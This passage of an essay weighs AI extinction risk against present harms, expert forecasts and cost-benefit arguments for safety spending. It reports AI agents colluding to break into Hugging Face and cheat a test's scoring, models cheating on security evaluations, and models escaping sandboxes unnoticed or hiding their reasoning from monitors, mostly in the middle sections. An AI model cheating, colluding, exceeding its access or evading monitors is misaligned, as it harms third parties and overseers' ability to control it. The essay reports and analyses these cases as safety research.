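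Another argument that the two concerns reinforce each other is that many rules, such as the audits that Brauner and Chan propose, would help with both kinds of danger. But some people worried about extinction think that concern about present harms has made it harder for them to be heard in Washington, because politicians' dislike of rules on bias has made the word "safety" unwelcome there.

### News coverage and online searches

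The pandemic reduced attention to other problems more clearly than it reduced worry about them. If AI risk also draws attention away from present harms, the effect should be easier to find in news coverage and online searches than in opinion surveys.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 articles. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, behind societal, legal, content-safety and cognitive risks and ahead of environmental ones. Extinction therefore did not dominate the news in the period when critics first complained about it. However, a ranking for the whole period cannot show whether present harms would have had more coverage if existential risks had had none. Many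 articles were also missing because of paywalls and dead links.

Google searches give a rough measure of how attention changes over time. In 2023, searches for most of the leading critics and their organisations were at least as common after the spring's warnings as before. One regression on search data from January 2022 onwards estimated how interest in 14 related topics moved with interest in existential risk from AI. It measured both in standard deviations (a typical size of fluctuation).

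When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 and for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Ten of the 14 estimates, including a small rise for "algorithmic bias", were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The two falls are weak evidence of displacement. Most searches about copyright have nothing to do with AI. The regression also assumes that only general interest in AI affects searches for both subjects, but a single news event could easily affect both.

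Later search data suggest that attention to present harms can also increase attention to AI risk. Trippenbach and colleagues report that "AI extinction" attracted few searches even after the 2023 statement, and that "AI regulation" attracted almost none until late August 2025. News coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot, then set off a large rise in searches for "AI suicide". Searches for regulation and extinction rose at the same time. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that search data are volatile, but the coverage of Raine's death seems to have increased interest in AI regulation more than the extinction statement did.

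The experiments show that a warning about extinction does not make people much less worried about present harms, at least in the short run. News coverage of AI risk could still displace coverage of present harms, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Money and researchers

The organisations best known for work on present harms do not seem to have struggled to raise funds after the warnings of 2023, judging by grants from the Ford Foundation, one of their main supporters. This suggests that the warnings did not take money away from that work.

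| Recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in August 2023 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years | $114,000, then $443,000 |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years | $333,000, then $550,000 |

In November 2023, ten American foundations also announced they would give more than $200 million to efforts against present harms, but set no timetable.

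These figures contradict the claim that worry about extinction caused an immediate collapse in funding. They are much weaker evidence against a smaller or slower loss. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so some of the money may reflect priorities from before the warnings. The two recipients are also among the most prominent in their field, and a smaller group might have lost funding without anyone noticing. Even these two might have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

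A better test would track donors to AI safety and find out what they stopped funding, if anything. Until someone does that, the claim that AI safety takes money away from work on present harms is untested, except in its crude form, which the 2023 grants contradict.

There is even less evidence about researchers. To test O'Sullivan's claim about the pull of money and prestige, someone would have to follow students over several years and compare those who had access to safety funding with similar students who did not. Whether AI safety draws researchers away from work on present harms is also untested.

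### Legislative time

Governments have limited agendas, but some subjects crowd out other issues more than others do. *Effects of the Core Functions of Government* (Jennings, Bevan and colleagues, 2011) studied the yearly speeches in which six governments, including those of Britain, France and the United States, set out their plans. When the economy, defence, foreign affairs or the running of government took up more of a speech, the government concentrated on fewer issues overall. Jennings and colleagues expected subjects outside these core functions, such as immigration, to rise and fall without reorganising the rest of the agenda.

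On this account, a recession or a war is more likely than a bill about AI catastrophe to draw attention away from a bill against biased algorithms. This could change if governments began to treat AI risk mainly as a matter of national security, because it would then be a core issue, like war and the economy.

What happened in 2023 fits that expectation fairly well. Even Buolamwini, who had warned that legislators' attention could be diverted, called President Biden's executive order on AI "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy, workers' rights and election interference, although introducing a bill takes far less time than passing one.

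The clearest case of displacement that year was the British government's AI Safety Summit in November. Of its four roundtables on risks, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers argued that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. This division of work is reasonable if those bodies and governments do their part. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas of this kind can make documented harms harder to see.

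In the United States, the biggest setback for federal rules on present harms came from opposition to regulation, not from fear of extinction. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Trump administration dismantled Biden's policies after the 2024 election because it considered them barriers to innovation. The administration also proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Congress rejected.

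State legislatures had enacted one AI-related law by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, a period in which warnings about AI risk grew louder. Migineishvili and colleagues also analysed the reports of 18 state committees on AI and found that they consistently emphasised the benefits of AI over its risks, which they often covered briefly and vaguely. If anything crowds out present harms in these reports, it is more likely to be enthusiasm for AI than fear of extinction.

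Critics can find a better example in federal policy in 2026. In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Officials who spend their time on such decisions cannot spend it on discrimination in hiring or lending. But the administration had already abandoned Biden's approach, so it might not have used the time for that anyway.

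Other parts of government were acting on present harms in the same months. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users.

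The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). An inquiry into safeguards could be useful both to people worried about present harms and to those worried about AI risk.

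The October lawsuits and the FTC inquiry show that governments can pursue present harms while AI risk dominates the news. The lawsuits came only weeks after the September warnings about extinction, but the timing does not show that the warnings encouraged them. Lawyers usually prepare such cases for months, and Florida had sued before the warnings. The attorneys general and the FTC were also using existing powers, which takes up no legislative time.

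No one has tested whether legislatures would have passed more laws on present harms without the warnings about AI risk. Critics could make a much stronger case by identifying a bill on bias, fraud or surveillance that failed because legislators spent the time on AI risk instead.

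## Is catastrophic AI risk still speculative?

Catastrophic AI risk is still speculative in the sense that nothing like it has happened before and experts disagree about how likely it is, but there is now some evidence for it.

Suppose inspectors find cracks in a bridge of a new design. No bridge of that design has ever collapsed, and engineers may disagree about whether this one has a 1% or a 20% chance of doing so. The cracks are still evidence of danger, because they are more likely in a bridge that will collapse than in one that won't.

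The same evidence can also move people's estimates further apart. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and another puts it at 20%. Both then learn something that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability, multiplies each person's odds by three, so the 2% becomes about 6% and the 20% becomes about 43%. Both people are now more worried, but the gap between them has grown from 18 percentage points to 37.

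### The newest estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the round of 19 May to 10 June 2026, in which the Institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

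The experts answered for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe happens | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Institute's summary gives no response rate and very little information about the spread of answers, but the spread is probably wide. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the panel's earlier forecasts and found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation.

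The same experts think a smaller disaster is much more likely. Their median estimate was a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%.

The most recent large survey about extinction itself is from 2023, when 2,778 AI researchers, about 15% of those invited, answered questions about the future of AI. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%.

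The change from 5% to 10% does not show that experts have become more worried, because the two questions are about different events. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity would count for the 2026 panel but not for the 2023 survey, if the survivors recovered. The 2023 question also had no deadline, and it included AI taking permanent control without killing anyone, which the 2026 question did not.

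The results also depend heavily on who answers. The audience at a public event at Harvard answered nearly the same question as the 2023 researchers, and their median fell in the 40–60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection, since people who attend an event on existential risk are likely to be worried about it already. Self-selection could also affect the 2023 survey to a lesser degree, because the 85% who did not take part may have been more or less worried than those who did.

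Kauk also asked 241 AI models the 2023 question, and their median answer was 10%. Their agreement is not independent support for that figure, because the models have probably learned from published surveys of experts.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and subject experts disagreed about the risk from AI by roughly a factor of ten, and we can't use past accuracy to decide which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared their forecasts on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate.

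Experts have raised their expectations of AI more clearly than their estimates of catastrophe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53% between the panel's first and eighth rounds. Some of their earlier forecasts now look cautious. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one of them in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

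### Why the estimates differ so much

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, explain how reasonable people can reach such different totals. The three philosophers describe four ways in which humanity could survive AI:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
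- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some of these systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of that is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on.

Small disagreements about the probability of each step grow when we multiply the probabilities together. In the following example, which uses invented figures, the middle forecaster differs from each of the others by 15 percentage points at every step.

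| Chance that this protection fails, if those above it have failed | Hopeful | Middle | Worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 55% | 70% | 85% |
| Cultural plateau | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| Alignment | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| Oversight | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | **3%** | **11%** | **29%** |

The middle total is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 0.112. The worried forecaster's total is about nine times the hopeful one's, although their individual estimates all differ by less than a factor of three. Cappelen and colleagues give more extreme cases. Someone who gives each protection a 90% chance of working gets a total of 1 in 10,000, and someone who gives each a 10% chance gets 66%.

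The condition "if those above it have failed" matters because oversight might work well for AI in general but badly for AI whose goals conflict with ours, since such a system would have a reason to hide. If the middle forecaster therefore raised the last figure from 50% to 80%, the total would rise from 11% to 18%.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. They note that someone who puts the chance of extremely powerful AI at 20% must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work to keep the total risk below 5%. But the 20% is a judgement, and they consider a period of a few thousand years, whereas the 2026 panel looked no further than 2100. They also accept that there could be other ways to survive, and a fifth protection with a 50% chance of working would halve every total in the table.

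Their totals also leave out futures in which AI rules over people who remain free in their private lives. AI risk as defined here includes any permanent loss of human control, so its probability could be higher than these totals.

### Is AI reaching a plateau?

Evidence from 2026 makes a technical plateau in the next few years look less likely. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

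METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks behind the 27-hour horizon come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that the times are those of a capable newcomer, not of someone who already knows the project. The horizon therefore does not mean that AI can do any job that takes a person 27 hours.

Models do much worse on messy work in real AI labs than on benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside two AI companies to estimate the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than projections from METR's benchmark. Experts can be as much as ten times faster than the newcomers METR timed, which would explain part of the gap but still leave a factor of three or four. OpenAI's figure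 also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

Longer time horizons are evidence that AI is becoming more capable, and perhaps that it could one day do research on its own. They provide no evidence about whether it would turn against people or could defeat them if it did.

A ban on dangerous research also remains a long way off, and a cultural plateau would require a worldwide one that lasted for millennia. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but that President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed with it. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement to keep AI under human control. The median expert on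 the 2026 panel saw a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

Accidents could make a ban more likely. Some forecasters on the panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Cappelen and colleagues note the uncomfortable consequence that preventing a small accident may also remove the shock that would have led to a ban.

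### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were using an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that some agents accepted failure at their own task to help the group.

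The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into several other systems over two months before anyone realised what they were doing. The incident is strong evidence that AI systems can cooperate to do serious things that nobody asked them to do.

The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction, because the agents were working toward a better test score, not power over people. To disempower humanity, agents would have to secure their own computing power and defeat people who were trying to stop them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, nevertheless wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her estimate is an informed impression rather than a measurement, and nobody knows how hard the remaining steps would be.

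The investigation also had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and could examine only the week of the attack. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in it, to search the records, and they were not confident they would have noticed if the model had lied to them.

Similar behaviour was already common on a smaller scale. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 tests each, and all five cheated. But more capable models did not cheat more often, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI thinks the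 behaviour depends more on how developers train a model than on its ability, which would mean that better training could reduce it.

The results for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra are mixed. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that it produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity tests, however, it carried out a full attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks happened much less often when the instructions spelled out what was off limits.

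### Can people still see what AI is doing?

Oversight weakened more visibly in 2026 than any other protection. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for AISI, that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected.

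Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests of this ability, says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written reasoning that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take such a student six minutes.

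AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (environments that restrict what a program can do) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45).

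These results show that a capable model can sometimes get past a monitor that sees only its actions, but not that models try to escape when nobody asks them to. AISI tested an unreleased version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

The protections in the survival-stories model could fail together. A model with harmful goals would be most dangerous if it could also hide its reasoning, and AISI found that newer models are better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to. An estimate that treats failures of alignment and oversight as independent will probably put the total risk too low.

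### Do the sceptics' premises still hold?

The most developed sceptical account is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, with people remaining in control. They call a risk speculative when we do not know whether its true probability is zero and further research could settle this. For example, the risk of an asteroid strike is speculative until astronomers have tracked the asteroid long enough to determine its path. By that definition, catastrophic AI risk can remain speculative even as evidence for it accumulates.

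One of their premises is that useful applications lag far behind advances in the laboratory. The events of 2026 support this fairly well. If Naam's estimates are right, models that complete day-long benchmark tasks are reliable for only minutes at a time on the daily work of the companies that built them. This lag gives institutions some time to adapt, although a catastrophe that began inside an AI company could happen before the rest of the economy adopts AI.

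They also argue that a dangerously unreliable system would fail in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones. The Hugging Face incident exposed a weakness in this argument, because the agents used access that nobody had granted them. The agents were also taking a test inside the company, where customers and regulators could not see them fail.

Another premise is that *ordinary security can contain AI even if its goals are imperfect*. The record of 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's containment failed for weeks, but when a model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems during an impossible test, it set off an alert and did no damage. In a more serious incident at AISI later, agents went beyond their task and took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it then paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests,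 tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. Ordinary precautions clearly help, but some depend on the monitoring that Taylor and colleagues found to be weakening.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified the limits of their account in a joint article with several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a much stronger general intelligence, and that one arriving soon would not be normal. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether and when such a system will arrive.

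*Humanity in the Age of AI*, completed at the end of November 2025, made bolder claims that have held up less well. It called catastrophic misalignment a hypothesis without evidence because nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or misalignment that developers could not fix.

The claim about self-improvement is still strictly true, since no AI has designed its successor without people. But AI now speeds up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with AI assistance accounting for around 80% of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the speedup as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Naam cites the economists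 Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* also presented shrinking gains on MMLU, a well-known test, as a sign of diminishing returns, with gains falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. METR's time horizons have no such ceiling, and they have kept growing.

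The claim that models lack strategic awareness is harder to defend after the Hugging Face incident, in which hundreds of agents divided up work and planned how to deceive a scoring system. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was monitoring it. Neither behaviour requires consciousness or a lasting wish for power. It is still unclear whether developers can fix such misbehaviour, since GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor in some tests and worse in others.

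Finally, *Humanity in the Age of AI* argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make us more sceptical of one in the near future. This would be a good argument if we could have expected an explosion during those years, but for most of that time no computer could help much with AI research, let alone take it over.

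## Can a small chance of catastrophe outweigh certain harm, counting only people alive today?

It can, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would cause about 8.2 billion deaths. Reducing its probability very slightly would therefore save as many lives in expectation as a large health programme. It is much harder to establish whether spending on AI risk reduces the probability even that much.

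### Price's rule

*Nature and the Machines* gives the rule that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, calls this rule "big bang, low bar" and wants it to become as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

Where the burden of proof falls depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Sending home someone with a heart attack may kill them, whereas keeping in a patient with indigestion wastes a bed for a night, so emergency doctors accept many false alarms. Criminal courts instead accept that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is the error they most want to avoid. Price argues that wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would be so harmful that the burden of proof falls on the people who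 want to dismiss it.

Price also suggests how low the risk should be. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers thought the chance was really about 1 in 100. In 1986 the shuttle Challenger exploded, killing its crew of seven. For AI, Price proposes the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 8,000 times that limit, even if progress is slow.

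The comparison with aviation is loose. Flying is safe partly because airlines have found affordable ways to prevent crashes, and nobody knows whether there are affordable ways to prevent an AI catastrophe.

Price's rule does settle whether to investigate the danger, because investigating is cheap. For example, $10 million could save about 2,400 people from malaria. Suppose an investigation costing the same amount had a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing human extinction if it would otherwise happen. The investigation would save more lives in expectation than the malaria programme if the risk of extinction was above about 1 in 3,400.

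Under this rule, neither someone with $10 million nor someone with $10 billion should ignore the risk, but the rule doesn't determine how much either should spend on it. It also applies to engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and provides no way to rank them against AI.

### A break-even calculation

To set a budget, we need to know what the money would achieve elsewhere. Malaria prevention is a demanding comparison because it saves lives unusually cheaply. In May 2026 GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities, approved $276 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the nets should prevent about 67,000 deaths, which works out at about $4,100 per death prevented.

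At that price, $1 billion saves about 243,000 lives. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projected a world population of 8.2 billion for July, which is about 34,000 times as many people. The same $1 billion spent on AI risk would therefore save as many lives in expectation as the nets if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 34,000, or about 0.003 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.997%.

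Changing the assumptions moves the break-even point, though mostly not very far.

| Assumption | Cut in risk that $1 billion must buy |
|---|---|
| $4,100 per life, and the catastrophe kills everyone | 1 in 34,000 |
| $5,500 per life, GiveWell's average for nets in 2022–2024 | 1 in 45,000 |
| $4,000 per life, GiveWell's average for malaria medicine | 1 in 33,000 |
| $100 per year of healthy life, with 40 years left to the average person | 1 in 33,000 |
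| $4,100 per life, counting 60 years for a child and 40 for the average person | 1 in 23,000 |
| $4,100 per life, and the catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | 1 in 3,400 |

The two averages come from GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) uses the $100 figure as the minimum standard for its health grants. The 40 and 60 years are rough assumptions. They matter because malaria mostly kills small children, who lose more years of life than the average victim of extinction would.

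GiveWell is uncertain about its figure too. Its best guess for the Congo grant is 16 times its benchmark, and the middle half of its estimates runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times. If the number of deaths prevented varies in proportion, the break-even point lies between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 26,000.

Two adjustments strengthen the case for work on AI risk. First, malaria charities spend where they can save the most lives before moving on to other areas, so a further $1 billion would do less good than the previous $1 billion. GiveWell (2021) illustrates this with an invented programme that saves lives for $5,000 each in the worst-affected areas and $8,000 each in the next. At $8,000 per life, the AI work would need to cut the risk of extinction by only 1 in 66,000 to match that. Second, the AI work might also prevent smaller disasters.

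A calculation that counts only people alive today, however, has to give less weight to more distant catastrophes. If the catastrophe would come in 2070, many of these people will have died of something else by then, and the survivors will have fewer years to lose.

### The doubtful number

The size of the risk, which people usually argue about, affects the break-even calculation only by changing the share of the risk that $1 billion has to remove to match the nets. If the risk is 10%, the money has to remove one part in 3,400 of it. If the risk is 1%, it has to remove one part in 340. Someone who thinks the risk is ten times smaller therefore needs the work to be ten times more effective. That is a large difference, but people can at least discuss it using forecasts and evidence about current systems.

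There is much less evidence about what share of the risk money would remove. A billion dollars might pay for a method of controlling AI that every laboratory adopts, or for a thousand papers that nobody uses. It might also increase the danger, for example if safety research helped companies build powerful systems sooner. Money is better spent on halving a 0.1% risk than on a 10% risk that nobody can reduce.

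The estimate also has to leave out whatever would have happened anyway. The Congo grant will help pay for 92 million nets, but GiveWell credits it with only 46 million, largely because it expects another funder to move money from buying nets to delivering them. An estimate for AI safety likewise has to subtract any research that companies would have done themselves.

### The value of a statistical life

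Governments usually compare the cost of a safety measure with what their own citizens would pay to be safer, rather than with the cost of malaria nets. To do this they use a figure called the *value of a statistical life*. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million, although none of them would agree to die for that sum.

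Economists estimate the figure from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs, from purchases such as bicycle helmets and smoke alarms, and from surveys. The US Department of Transportation uses $13.7 million for analyses with a base year of 2024. The EPA (2024), the country's environmental regulator, recommends $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. The estimates behind the EPA's figure vary a lot, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million.

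Both figures are more than 2,500 times what GiveWell expects to pay to save a life in Congo. The gap reflects what Americans can afford to pay for safety and how cheaply nets prevent deaths, not that an American life matters more. So a programme can be good value by the US government's standards and still save far fewer lives than a donor could save with the same money.

### What should governments pay?

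In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the government method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance that any of these three causes such a catastrophe at about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade.

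They then propose a package of precautions for the United States that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and value it in four steps:

1. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. At least five-ninths of Americans would die in such a catastrophe, so the package saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
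4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit comfortably exceeds the cost. About 80% of it, measured in years of life, goes to Americans who were alive in 2025, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even without counting anyone born later. Shulman and Thornley think the reduction in risk is closer to 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a higher value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

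The argument depends mostly on the size of the reduction in the first step. To support it, they ask readers to imagine all the versions of our world that fit the evidence, and suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may well be, but the thought experiment restates their judgement more vividly without adding evidence for it. If the reduction were below about 0.06 percentage points, the package would fail their most cautious test.

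AI is also a small part of the package. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, out of about $320 billion that they itemise, and most of the rest is for pandemics. The case for the pandemic measures is firmer because their value can be estimated from past pandemics, while there are no past AI disasters that allow the same calculation. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another pandemic like it by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year.

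During COVID-19, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the population. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) points out that many experts think the danger from AI is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

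His model has a single risk of extinction at the end of a decade. In the baseline case:

- the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything;
- spending can remove at most half of it;
- spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part;
- future generations count for nothing.

Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was low or the spending ineffective.

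These recommendations appear too high even under his assumptions. GDP per head is around $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $134,000. In return, the risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch arises because the equations include the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the lost consumption from only one.

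If we count all ten years, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best policy is to spend nothing. The return rises in proportion to the risk, so spending becomes worthwhile when the risk reaches about 2.4%, or at a lower risk if the work is more effective than Jones assumes. The median estimate among AI researchers in the 2023 survey was 5%, although for a broader event than extinction. Jones's approach can therefore justify substantial spending, but not at a 1% risk with his baseline assumptions.

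The table compares what each analysis assumes $1 billion buys with what that sum would need to buy. The figures are not discounted, and those for Shulman and Thornley are averages over their whole package.

| | Cut in the risk of catastrophe from $1 billion |
|---|---|
| Needed to match malaria nets, counting everyone | 1 in 34,000 |
| Needed to be worth $1 billion to Americans, at $10 million a life | 1 in 3.3 million |
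| Shulman and Thornley, cautious assumption | 1 in 400,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred assumption | 1 in 80,000 |
| Jones, baseline assumption, first $1 billion | 1 in 8 million |

Shulman and Thornley's package easily passes the American test but does less good per dollar than nets. Jones's baseline fails both.

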